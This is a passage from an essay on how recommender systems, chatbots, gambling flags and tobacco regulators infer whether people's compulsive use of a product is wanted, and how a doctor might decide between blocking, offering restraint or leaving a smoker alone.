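Starting from the first row, the company could lengthen sessions from five items to nine in two ways. One raises their value by 8 and the other lowers it by 4, but the company can't tell from session length which it has done.

The reflective part knows about the impulsive part and decides whether to open the app. Once p passes about 0.91, a visit leaves her worse off, so she stays away. If a company gradually made its content harder to stop consuming, her sessions would get longer and longer until she suddenly deleted the app.

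Moreish content can be better for users, because people often enjoy the things they find hard to put down. Suppose m rises steadily from 3 to 4 as p goes from 0 to 1. A session is then worth most to the user when p is about 0.55, where its value is 11.5, compared with 10 when the content isn't moreish at all. If p rises further, the value falls, reaching zero at about 0.94. Engagement can also mislead when nothing is moreish, for example when someone has to watch a long series of repair videos because the app didn't show her the short one that would have answered her question. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that maximizing engagement is nearly best for users if no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable.

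They suggest using surveys to find out which kind of content a company has. If satisfaction first rises with session length and then falls, the content is probably valuable but moreish. The company can also ask users how long they wanted to stay and compare the answers with how long they stayed. It shouldn't simply minimize the difference, though, because a user who never opens the app has no unwanted use, and even at the best p in the example above, the user views about 1.2 items more than she wants.

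The impulsive part works much like the hot mode in Bernheim and Rangel's theory, because it acts regardless of what the user prefers. Kleinberg and colleagues choose to measure the user's welfare by the reflective part alone, which is the same kind of value judgment as the long-run standard for Dana. They also leave out the consumption stock, so in their model yesterday's session doesn't affect how much she wants today's.

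### How much phone use is unwanted?

In *Digital addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) ran an experiment that measured both self-control problems and the effect of past use. In 2020 they recruited about 2,000 American adults through Facebook advertisements and installed an app that recorded screen time on their Android phones. They focused on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

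To measure the effect of past use, the researchers paid some participants $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. Six weeks after the payments ended, these participants still used the apps 12 minutes a day less than the control group.

To measure self-control problems, the researchers let some participants set daily limits for each app, which took effect the next day. Using the limits was optional and unpaid, but 89% used them, and average app use fell by 22 minutes a day over 12 weeks. Participants were also willing to pay an average of $4.20 to keep the limits for three more weeks. As with Dana's locked box, a person who always stuck to her plans would have little reason to pay for them.

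Allcott and colleagues then fitted an economic model to these results and estimated that, without self-control problems, people would use the apps 31% less, or 48 minutes less a day. The limits reduced use by less than half that amount. One likely reason is that people set their limits too generously, since the original paper, *Digital Addiction* (2022), found that they were only partly aware of their self-control problems.

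People also vary widely around the average. Self-control problems added less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. A designer who cut everyone's time by 31% would take away time that the first group wanted and leave the second group with much of its unwanted use.

The estimate also does not mean that people would be better off without the apps. Allcott and colleagues put the loss from overuse at about $20 billion a year for all American users, while estimates of the benefit from a single platform range from $50 billion to over $300 billion. In the group that received payments, cutting down improved overall well-being slightly, by 0.09 standard deviations, but had no significant effect on happiness, life satisfaction, depression or anxiety. The reductions lasted six weeks at most, which may be too short to affect life satisfaction.

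The 31% figure may not apply to today's apps, because the experiment took place early in the pandemic, before short videos became so common. Weighting the sample to resemble the American population raises the estimate. But the researchers guided participants through setting their limits, and they say that merely offering the feature would probably have had a smaller effect.

### Asking people what they want to see

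The phone experiment shows how much time people would rather not spend, but it doesn't identify the posts they don't want. For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues asked 806 Twitter users about individual tweets in February 2023. They collected the top ten tweets from Twitter's engagement ranking for each person and the ten most recent tweets from accounts that person followed. They showed these in random order and asked questions including whether the person wanted to see tweets like each one.

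Overall, people rated the tweets chosen by the engagement ranking slightly higher than those in the chronological list, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they rated the political tweets it chose 0.18 standard deviations lower than the chronological list's political tweets, which were also much less angry. Twitter's own tests had found that people spent more time on the site with the engagement ranking, so at least for political tweets, use was a poor guide to what people said they wanted. For tweets in general, the engagement ranking did no worse than the chronological list, which is evidence that it doesn't mainly show people things they would rather avoid.

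Milli and colleagues also tried ranking the same tweets, about 20 per person, by what people said they wanted. The resulting feed was less angry and less partisan, mostly because it contained fewer tweets from the reader's political opponents and less hostility toward the reader's own side. Hostility toward the other side stayed about the same. These results may be a poor guide to what this ranking could do with a whole platform's tweets, because it had so few to choose from and half of them had been picked for engagement.

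Companies have begun to use such answers. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a survey that asks a random sample of viewers how well the video they just saw matches their interests. When Meta's earlier rules identified a video as matching a viewer's interests, the viewer agreed only 48.3% of the time. A program trained on the survey answers raised this to 63.2%. In a test with over 10 million users, high ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84% and total engagement rose by 5.2%.

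The higher ratings suggest that people saw videos they liked better. Meta also counts the rise in engagement as a success, but in Kleinberg and colleagues' model it could be good or bad for users. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) similarly treats gains in viewing time during a seven-day test as a sign of lasting value to users. The short-video system it describes was trained on satisfaction questionnaires, but a user can truthfully answer on a questionnaire that a video matches her interests while wishing she had stopped watching two hours earlier.

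*Recommendation and Temptation* (Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck, 2024) uses ratings and choices together to separate an item's lasting value ("enrichment") from its immediate appeal ("temptation"). It assumes that both affect choices and ratings, but that enrichment counts for more when people rate something than when they choose it. For example, enrichment might have a weight of 0.3 and temptation 0.7 in someone's choices, compared with 0.8 and 0.2 in her ratings.

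| | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score | Rating score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long documentary | 8 | 2 | 3.8 | 6.8 |
| Gossip clip on another app | 2 | 8 | 6.2 | 3.2 |
| Well-made thriller | 6 | 7 | 6.7 | 6.2 |

If the app recommends only the documentary, which she would rate highest, she goes to the other app and watches the clip, which gives her an enrichment of 2. If it recommends the thriller, she stays and gets an enrichment of 6. One of the three authors once ordered *Lawrence of Arabia* on DVD and returned it unwatched four months later, but did watch it on a 15-hour flight.

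In simulations and on a public set of film ratings, this method did better than methods that ignored temptation. It depends on people being more reflective when they rate than when they choose. That is plausible for films, but people may rate a worthy documentary highly because they think they ought to like it, just as smokers may say they want to quit because others expect it.

### Return visits

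People don't rate most of what they watch, so some researchers look at whether they come back. In *System-2 Recommenders*, Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024) assume that each visit to an app makes further visits more likely in two ways. An impulsive pull fades quickly, while the effect of finding something useful lasts much longer. A reader might return the same evening for more celebrity gossip, but keep returning for months after finding a recipe that worked. The researchers prove that, under these assumptions, the times of people's visits and what they looked at are enough to separate the two effects. The app could then recommend content that has the lasting effect.

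The proof shows that the method can separate a short-lived effect from a long-lived one, but that the long-lived one reflects value is only an assumption. A habit can last a long time too. In the phone experiment, three weeks of using the apps less still had an effect six weeks later. If this method treated Dana's evening cigarettes as visits, it could mistake years of habit for lasting satisfaction. Agarwal and colleagues say they don't model long-term addictive behavior, and they tested the method only on simulated users.

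In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues at Meta asked people in 18 countries how likely they were to return to the platform for more posts like the one they had just seen. The 63,708 answers were better than engagement at predicting whether people returned the next day. They also did better than answers to two other questions, which asked whether a video matched people's interests and whether it was worth their time.

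Bakhshi and colleagues present this as a measure of long-term value to users. But if someone asked Dana after a cigarette how likely she was to come back for another, she could correctly answer "very likely" however much she wanted to stop, because she would be predicting her behavior. Asking whether the cigarette was worth it would reveal more about her values, even if her answer predicted tomorrow's smoking less well.

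### Flagging harmful gambling

A system that flags harmful gambling makes nearly the opposite assumption, that some patterns of play are probably unwanted even though the gambler keeps choosing them. It can track how much a customer deposits and loses, how long he plays and whether he raises his bets after losing. The American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, as Allcott and colleagues summarize it, describes gambling disorder as continuing to gamble despite harm and having difficulty controlling it. A betting account shows that a customer keeps playing and losing, but not whether he has tried to stop or can afford the losses.

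Some patterns are more revealing because the customer reverses his own decision. Suppose he asks at noon to transfer his winnings to his bank, then cancels the transfer at midnight and bets the money. A consistent planner might do this once after a change of plans, but if it happens every Friday, present bias or a hot mode is a better explanation.

Errors are a serious problem even for a fairly accurate system, because most customers don't gamble harmfully. Suppose 300 of a company's 10,000 customers gamble harmfully, and the system flags 80% of them and 10% of everyone else. It flags 240 people correctly and 970 wrongly. It classifies about 90% of customers correctly, but about four in five of the people it flags don't gamble harmfully.

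Measuring the errors requires some other evidence of who is being harmed. One option is self-exclusion, in which a gambler asks a company to bar him. Like other commitment choices, it misses people who overestimate their self-control. If only 60 of the 300 had excluded themselves, a system that correctly identified all 300 would appear to be wrong about 240. A questionnaire would find some of the others, if they recognized the problem and answered honestly.

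### Long conversations with chatbots

A chatbot's developer can measure how long people talk to it and how often they come back, and some chatbots suggest a break after a long session. Session length alone is a poor sign of compulsive use. A student may be glad to have spent four hours working through a statistics course, while another user may have meant to stop at 11 p.m. and still be typing at 3 a.m.

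Kleinberg and colleagues' model helps to show when a break reminder is useful. They treat a reminder in a feed as an item that has little value and isn't moreish, but doesn't use up the user's interest. Suppose one chatbot reply in ten is such a reminder. For the person who can't say goodnight, with the very moreish content in the earlier table, the average session falls from 14 items to about 10, and its value rises from 1 to about 5. For the student, whose content isn't moreish, the interruptions lower the value slightly, from 10 to about 9.4.

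The value of a long session also depends on what else the person could be doing. If the alternative is worth only half as much, the same 14-item session is worth 8 instead of 1. A widower who talks to a chatbot every evening may value the company, as Dana may value smoking with her neighbor, and he may have nobody else to talk to at that hour. His heavy use is then weak evidence that he would rather stop. But heavy use can't show that the chatbot is good for him either, since without it he might have called his sister.

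Unlike a video feed, a chatbot often receives the user's own account of what she wants. She may type that she should have gone to bed an hour ago, or that she has stopped seeing her friends. The first statement is similar to Dana saying that tonight's cigarette is a mistake. It is better evidence of what the user wants than the number of messages she sends, but a developer who counts only minutes ignores it.

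### What the systems assume and leave out

Most of these systems could use evidence that they or their operators already have, or could easily collect.

| System | What it assumes | Evidence it leaves unused |
|---|---|---|
| Feed that ranks by predicted use | Use shows value, as in rational addiction | Time limits that users set, and later regret |
| Meta's interest survey | Interest in a video shows that it was worth showing | Whether the user wanted to be watching at that hour |
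| Anwar and colleagues' method | Temptation affects choices more than ratings | Commitment choices and the effect of past use |
| Agarwal and colleagues' method | Lasting returns show value and brief ones show impulse | What users say, and whether a habit explains their return |
| Gambling flags based on account activity | Certain patterns are probably unwanted | Whether the gambler endorses his play and can afford it |
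| Chatbot break reminders based on session length | Long sessions may go on after the user has had enough | The purpose of the conversation and what the user says about it |

Allcott and colleagues report that the March 2026 decision in *K.G.M. v. Meta* found Meta and Google liable for deliberately designing addictive social media platforms. Thousands of other lawsuits make similar allegations.

A finding that a company designed its platform to be addictive doesn't show how much of any one user's time was unwanted. The phone experiment gives an estimate for adults. Its participants were 34 on average, and the main effects were similar for those under 30. It included nobody under 18, although much of the public argument about addictive design is about children and teenagers.

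## Deciding whether to endorse a choice, override it or ask

In November 2010 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed graphic warnings on every pack of cigarettes. US agencies must compare the costs and benefits of any major regulation, so the FDA estimated what better health would be worth to smokers who quit. It then halved that figure to account for the pleasure of smoking they would lose. This meant choosing an observation model for millions of smokers, and economists were still arguing about the choice 15 years later.

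### How much pleasure does a quitter lose?

Economists measure the lost pleasure as consumer surplus, the amount by which a product's value to the buyer exceeds its price. Suppose a pack costs $8 and does $10 of harm to the smoker's later health. A smoker who counts the harm in full buys the pack only if its pleasure is worth at least $18 to her. If a warning stops her from buying it, she gains $10 in health but loses at least $10 in surplus, so she is no better off. A smoker who ignores the harm will buy the pack even if its pleasure is worth barely $8 to her, in which case she loses almost no surplus by going without it.

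A smoker with a β of 0.6 is in between. She buys a pack when its pleasure is worth at least $14, so giving up a pack she was only just willing to buy costs her $6 in surplus, or 60% of the health gain. For packs like this one, the right cutoff equals β.

The cut should be larger for packs she wanted more. *Tobacco Regulation and Cost-Benefit Analysis* (Levy, Norton and Smith, 2016) shows that a cut of one half is exactly right in a special case, where smokers ignore all of the harm and a policy reduces their smoking to what they would choose if they counted it. The first pack they give up was worth little more to them than its price and the last was worth almost $10 more, so they lose an average of $5 a pack.

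FDA instead relied on a suggestion by the economist David Cutler that the loss might be around 50%. Anti-smoking groups and an economist working for the tobacco industry both complained that the figure had no support. For the final rule in 2011, FDA used models of present bias and temptation and gave a range of 10% to 93%. A federal court blocked the graphic warnings in 2012, but only because FDA had not shown that they would reduce smoking, so the judges never considered how to count lost pleasure. In 2014, when FDA proposed to regulate e-cigarettes and cigars, it put the loss at 67% to 84%.

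Many critics argued that what smokers buy is a poor measure of what they enjoy. Song, Brown and Glantz (2014), in *When Health Policy and Empirical Evidence Collide*, point out that 88% of smokers start before 18, and that many later announce plans to quit so that other people's disapproval will make smoking harder. They also cite a study that fitted the rational addiction model to data from simulated smokers who never looked ahead. The model fitted well, so a good fit to real smokers is weak evidence that they look ahead.

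Frank Chaloupka, Jonathan Gruber and Kenneth Warner wanted FDA to leave out lost pleasure. Gruber, whose own model FDA had used, called the agency's approach "a misapplication of my work", according to Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Top Economists Tell FDA Its…*. But leaving out lost pleasure is right only if smokers ignore the harm completely or get nothing from the cigarettes they would give up. Smoking fell sharply after the health warnings of the 1960s, so at least some smokers take the harm into account.

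Surplus is the value of a pack beyond its price, so the calculation already includes the money quitters save. Slides from Economics for Health (2012) raise a weaker objection that counts this money twice. They argue that quitters spend it on other things, which would make up for nearly all of the lost surplus.

On the other side, Reason Foundation's *Consumer Surplus in the FDA's Tobacco Regulations* argues that FDA must count all of the surplus. In a comment that tobacco companies paid for, the economist Kip Viscusi told FDA that smokers know the risks and may even overestimate them. That would answer the objection that smokers are ignorant of the risks, but smokers can know the risks and still be present-biased.

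### The rational benchmark

Cutler later helped argue for a much smaller cut. *Economic Approaches to Estimating Benefits of Regulations Affecting Addictive Goods* (Cutler, Jessup and colleagues, 2016) compares four ways to estimate what smokers gain from a regulation.

One method is to ask how much smokers will pay for help with quitting. Smokers in one trial would pay $320 for help that raised their chance of success by 5 percentage points, which implies that quitting is worth $320 / 0.05, or $6,400, to them. Estimates of the health benefits often run to hundreds of thousands of dollars. Either lost pleasure cancels nearly all of those benefits or smokers undervalue the help, and this method can't show which is true.

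A second way is to track people's well-being after they quit. It usually rises, but people who quit by choice may be those with the most to gain. A third way is to calculate the loss from a model of addiction such as Gruber and Köszegi's. But published estimates of β, the present-bias parameter, run from 0.4 to 0.9, so the model can justify almost any cut.

Cutler and colleagues prefer the fourth, the rational benchmark, which doesn't require the analyst to say what mistake smokers are making. The analyst picks a group who are probably well informed and smoke about as much as they really want to, then uses that group's demand for cigarettes to value what other smokers would lose. Australia's Productivity Commission had used a similar method for gambling, estimating from recreational gamblers how much problem gamblers would bet if their behavior matched their preferences. Jin, Kenkel and Liu's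 *Retrospective and Prospective Benefit-Cost Analyses of US Anti-Smoking Policies* used college-educated smokers aged 30 to 45 as its benchmark. Cutler and colleagues tried both that group and smokers without high nicotine dependence.

When the method was applied to a hypothetical regulation that reduces smoking by 10%, lost pleasure cancelled about 5% of the health gains of people who quit if most of them missed cigarettes only for a while, and up to 20% if some went on missing them. After subtracting lost pleasure, FDA's original estimate left $50 of every $100 in health gains, while the benchmark leaves $80 to $95. People who never start probably lose even less, because the taste for cigarettes comes largely from smoking them.

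The method assumes that dependent smokers would have the same tastes as the benchmark group if they stopped making mistakes. The cut is too small if heavy smokers smoke more partly because they enjoy it more, and too large if the benchmark smokers also have some present bias. A clearly content group is also hard to find, since only 3.6% of smokers in the 2015 survey had very low discontent.

FDA has not adopted the benchmark. In 2016 it avoided the question for e-cigarettes and cigars by calculating only how large the benefits would have to be to justify the costs. In January 2025 it proposed reducing the nicotine in cigarettes until they are barely addictive or not addictive at all. FDA's analysis of that proposal, *Tobacco Product Standard for Nicotine Yield of Cigarettes*, discusses lost pleasure at length but estimates neither its size nor its direction. It argues that no reasonable estimate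 would change its conclusion, because preventing deaths from secondhand smoke would by itself be worth about $1.7 trillion, far more than the estimated costs.

This is a sensible way to avoid the dispute when the benefits to other people are that large. It would help less with a rule that mainly benefits smokers. The nicotine proposal also has opponents inside the government. The SBA Office of Advocacy's *Advocacy Files Comment Letter on FDA’s Nicotine Yield Proposed Rule* (2025) recommends withdrawing it because of the harm to small businesses.

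Some economists now try to measure smokers' mistakes directly, though there is still no agreed method. *Cost-Benefit Analysis of Tobacco Regulations* (Kenkel, 2025) gives a preliminary estimate, from an experiment with hypothetical choices, that smokers overvalue a pack by $4.15 on average.

### Blocking, offering or leaving alone

Dana's doctor is deciding about one person and can assign probabilities to the models instead of choosing one. After Dana paid for the locked box, the probabilities were 0.05 for rational addiction, 0.26 for present bias and 0.69 for cue-triggered use. For each possible action, the doctor works out what Dana would gain or lose under each model, weights the results by these probabilities and subtracts the burden of the action itself. Leaving Dana alone counts as zero. The figures are illustrative and apply to an evening on which she would otherwise smoke.

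Smoking is worth −0.83 to Dana on average. This combines an expected gain of 0.11, in case she is a rational addict, with an expected loss of 0.94 under the other two models. If the doctor blocked the cigarette, for example by having a relative take the pack away, Dana would avoid the average loss of 0.83, but she would also lose some freedom and perhaps some trust in her doctor and her relative. If those further losses amount to 1, blocking leaves her 0.17 worse off.

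The doctor could instead offer restraint that Dana may decline, such as the box for another month. Suppose she would use it half the time under either of the two non-rational models and never if she is a rational addict. The offer would then prevent half of the expected loss, or 0.47. If we subtract 0.05 for the bother of the offer, the net gain is 0.42 an evening. The offer prevents less harm than blocking does, but it burdens her much less and lets her smoke the cigarette if she has good reason to.

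The ranking depends on the costs and on how often she would accept.

| What changes | Block | Offer restraint | Leave alone | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.17 | +0.42 | 0 | Offer |
| Blocking costs 0.3 instead of 1 | +0.53 | +0.42 | 0 | Block |
| She accepts 10% of the time instead of half | −0.17 | +0.04 | 0 | Offer, barely |
| She accepts 1% of the time | −0.17 | −0.04 | 0 | Leave alone |
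| Offering costs 0.5 instead of 0.05 | −0.17 | −0.03 | 0 | Leave alone |

With the other figures unchanged, blocking is better than offering only if the penalty for blocking is below 0.41, and offering is better than leaving her alone only if she accepts more than about 5% of the time. Acceptance can be lower than that. Viscusi's 2002 article for the Cato Institute describes a study of 11,709 smokers in the Philadelphia area, 41% of whom said they would be interested in a clinic to help them quit. When researchers arranged one, 150 people used it, just over 1% of the total. Dana has already paid for a box once, so she is more likely than most smokers to accept, but the doctor should still offer something that takes less effort than going to a clinic.

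The evening figures may also understate what Dana would gain by quitting for good. The cigarette's benefit averages about 9.2 across the three models, so tonight the lost pleasure offsets about 92% of the health gain. That is far above Cutler and colleagues' 5–20%, but it applies while Dana still has her craving. If she missed cigarettes that much for six months and not at all for the next nine and a half years, lost pleasure would offset only about 5% of the health gain over the ten years. A doctor who thinks a month with the box could lead to lasting abstinence should also count this long-term gain.

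### When it is worth asking first

The doctor could find out more before deciding, but waiting is only worthwhile if the answer might change what she does. In the first row of the table, knowing for certain which model is true would barely help. She would still offer restraint under the two non-rational models. Under the rational model she would not offer it, which would spare Dana only the 0.05 of bother.

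Asking is worth much more if Dana has declined restraint. The probabilities are then 0.30, 0.19 and 0.51, and smoking is worth −0.02 to her on average. Suppose blocking carries a penalty of 0.3 and she would accept a further offer one time in ten. Without more evidence, the doctor's best option is to make the offer, which gains about 0.02. A doctor who knew the true model would leave a rational Dana alone and block the cigarette otherwise, for an average gain of almost 0.5 an evening. No test gives certainty, but the potential gain is large enough to justify a few weeks of reminders on randomly chosen evenings.

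### Why the two errors are not equally bad

On any one evening, wrongly blocking Dana's cigarette harms her more than wrongly allowing it. If smoking is a mistake, the cigarette does her about 1 unit of harm, averaged over the two non-rational models. If she is a rational addict, losing it does her 2.2 units of harm. Even if blocking did no other harm, her doctor would need to be at least 69% sure that smoking is a mistake before blocking it. For someone who uses heroin alone, wrongly endorsing one dose could kill him. If the harm from that error were 100 instead of 1, about a 2% chance that he was making a mistake would be enough to justify stopping him.

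Errors that can be undone matter less. Someone who wrongly takes away Dana's cigarettes can return them the next day, whereas losing a lung to smoking is permanent. *The case for banning cigarettes* (Grill and Voigt, 2015) cites estimates that smokers who quit at 40, 50 and 60 gain about 9, 6 and 3 years of life. Delaying quitting by ten years therefore shortens a smoker's life by about three years, and delaying by a month shortens it by about nine days. Dana's doctor can reasonably spend a month gathering evidence once, but not every year. Overriding her may have lasting effects too, since a patient who feels tricked may stop telling her doctor the truth.

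Who is harmed by a mistake also matters. A doctor who wrongly blocks Dana's cigarettes loses nothing that evening, and a company that earns money from a compulsive habit profits by wrongly endorsing it. Neither has a strong reason to notice the error. The law deals with this problem by imposing fiduciary duties, which require people such as doctors and trustees to act with loyalty and care toward those who depend on them. *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (Benthall and Shekman, 2023) explains how designers could build AI systems that comply with such duties. One advantage it describes is that the person can have the decision reviewed once its results are known.

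A rule that applies to everyone can harm people who get none of its benefits. Grill and Voigt argue for a complete ban on selling cigarettes, assuming that it would work. They accept that a ban would fail to respect some people's autonomous choices and could make some of them worse off, including very old smokers who might not live long enough to benefit. They suggest licenses for these smokers, and they think the gains in well-being and equality outweigh the harms. Their case is strongest for people who have not started smoking, because these people have not learned to want the pleasure they would give up.

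An override can also prevent the evidence that would show it was wrong from appearing. If a relative locks up every cigarette for 100 evenings, Dana won't smoke on any of those evenings whichever model is true, so the probability of rational addiction stays at 5%. Her relative may even take the evenings without smoking as proof that the lock is working.

The doctor learns more each time Dana responds to an offer. If a rational Dana would always decline and the other two would decline half the time, one refusal raises the probability of rational addiction from 5% to about 10%. Five independent refusals would raise it to 63%. Her refusals are not fully independent, since whatever made her refuse on Monday may still apply on Tuesday, but the doctor would still have a reason to reconsider. Endorsing her smoking is not neutral either, because every cigarette strengthens the craving and adds another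 evening to a record that looks like a preference for smoking.

### Relying only on rankings that never reverse

The calculation requires a probability for every model and a value for every outcome. Some economists have looked for rules that require less. In a 2009 paper, Bernheim and Rangel proposed that one option counts as better for a person than another only if she never chooses the other when both are available. Suppose a diner always orders fish rather than liver when a menu has both, but her choice between fish and pasta depends on which is listed first. The rule ranks fish above liver but does not rank fish against pasta.

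If Dana's β is 0.6, the rule ranks never smoking above always smoking but leaves tonight's cigarette unranked. The doctor could then help her plan to quit for good without deciding whether tonight's cigarette is a mistake.

Infante and colleagues objected that the rule gives no answer when a person's choices vary. Applied strictly, it gives almost no answers, since a single careless choice in the other direction cancels a ranking. Bernheim and Rangel can reply that the rule should give no answer when choices conflict, because those choices don't settle the matter. They also allow an observer to discard choices the person made while misunderstanding her options. If Dana smokes much less when reminded of harm she already knows about, an observer could argue for discarding some of her evening choices.

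But deciding which choices to discard again requires an observation model. Bernheim and Rangel warned in 2005 that economists who disregard people's choices should "set a high scientific threshold" for doing so, and Kenkel quotes this passage in asking for strong evidence of smokers' mistakes. A high threshold protects Dana from being wrongly overridden but not from being wrongly endorsed while the evidence is gathered, so it makes more sense for blocking her choice than for making an offer she can refuse.

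### Helping people who err at little cost to those who don't

Colin Camerer and four colleagues, including O'Donoghue and Rabin, proposed a rule called asymmetric paternalism in 2003. It favors policies that greatly help people who make mistakes and cost everyone else little or nothing. If p is the share of people who make the mistake, a policy passes when

p × benefit to people who err > (1 − p) × cost to people who don't + cost of running it

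A cooling-off period for door-to-door sales is a simple example. A customer who bought a vacuum cleaner under pressure can cancel, while one who wanted it loses almost nothing. The offer to Dana fits the rule too, since a rational smoker loses only 0.05 from it.

The rule can go wrong if the people who respond to a policy are not the people making the mistake. Suppose half of smokers lose 2 units of well-being from a cigarette and the other half gain 1. A warning that deters one in ten smokers does good if they all come from the first half and harm if they all come from the second, although smoking falls equally in both cases. In *When do "Nudges" Increase Welfare?*, Allcott, Cohen and colleagues (2022) show that a warning's effect on well-being depends on both its average effect and whether it increases or reduces the variation in people's mistakes. In an earlier draft, they found that labels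 on sugary drinks and cars changed behavior in the intended direction but may have left people worse off.

Kenkel suspects that graphic cigarette warnings have this fault. His preliminary estimate is that they would cost American smokers $3.3 billion and bring $0.39 billion in benefits, because the smokers who overvalue cigarettes don't respond, while the others still have to look at the pictures. *Fear or Knowledge* describes an experiment in which the pictures reduced the share of people choosing cigarettes mainly by causing fear and disgust.

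Defenders of asymmetric paternalism can answer that such a warning fails their own test, since it puts more than a small burden on people who make no mistake. Its failure shows that a policy has to reach the right people, but doesn't rule out that some policies can. A smoker can decline a locked box but can't decline the picture on her pack. Even with the box, Dana's doctor should check which patients accept it. If they are mostly light smokers who rarely regret a cigarette, the offer is reaching the wrong people.

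### Instructions given in advance

In an advance directive, someone who is calm tells others how to treat her later. Some people with bipolar disorder ask in advance for hospital treatment even if they refuse it during a manic episode. On a Sunday morning, Dana could write that her sister should keep Dana's cigarettes until Friday, whatever Dana says in the meantime. A willing addict would have no reason to write this.

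After such an instruction, blocking Dana can respect her autonomy. Grill and Voigt describe a smoker who asks her partner to help keep their home free of cigarettes. Someone who prevented this arrangement would protect her freedom to smoke but fail to respect her autonomy. If being blocked at her own request carries a penalty of only 0.3 for Dana, blocking is worth 0.53 an evening, more than the 0.42 from an offer.

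But Dana may be wrong when she writes the instruction, since people tend to underestimate their cravings when they are calm, as the buprenorphine experiment suggested. She may also have a reason on Wednesday that she couldn't foresee on Sunday, such as a death in the family. Her sister would then be enforcing a guess that Dana made when she knew less.

A better instruction can meet much of this objection. Dana could write it the morning after a bad evening, when she remembers the craving, and allow herself one exception a week. The smoker in the earlier example loses 2 on each of four ordinary evenings and gains 10 on a terrible fifth. If she saves her exception for the terrible evening, she is 8 better off over the five than she would be without the instruction. If she uses it on an ordinary evening, she is 4 worse off. The instruction is therefore worth having if she has more than a one-in-three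 chance of saving the exception for the terrible evening.

The arrangement should also expire. After a month, Dana's sister could give the cigarettes back for a week and then ask whether Dana wants to renew it. By then Dana would have experienced evenings with and without the lock, so she would no longer be guessing about her cravings when she decided.
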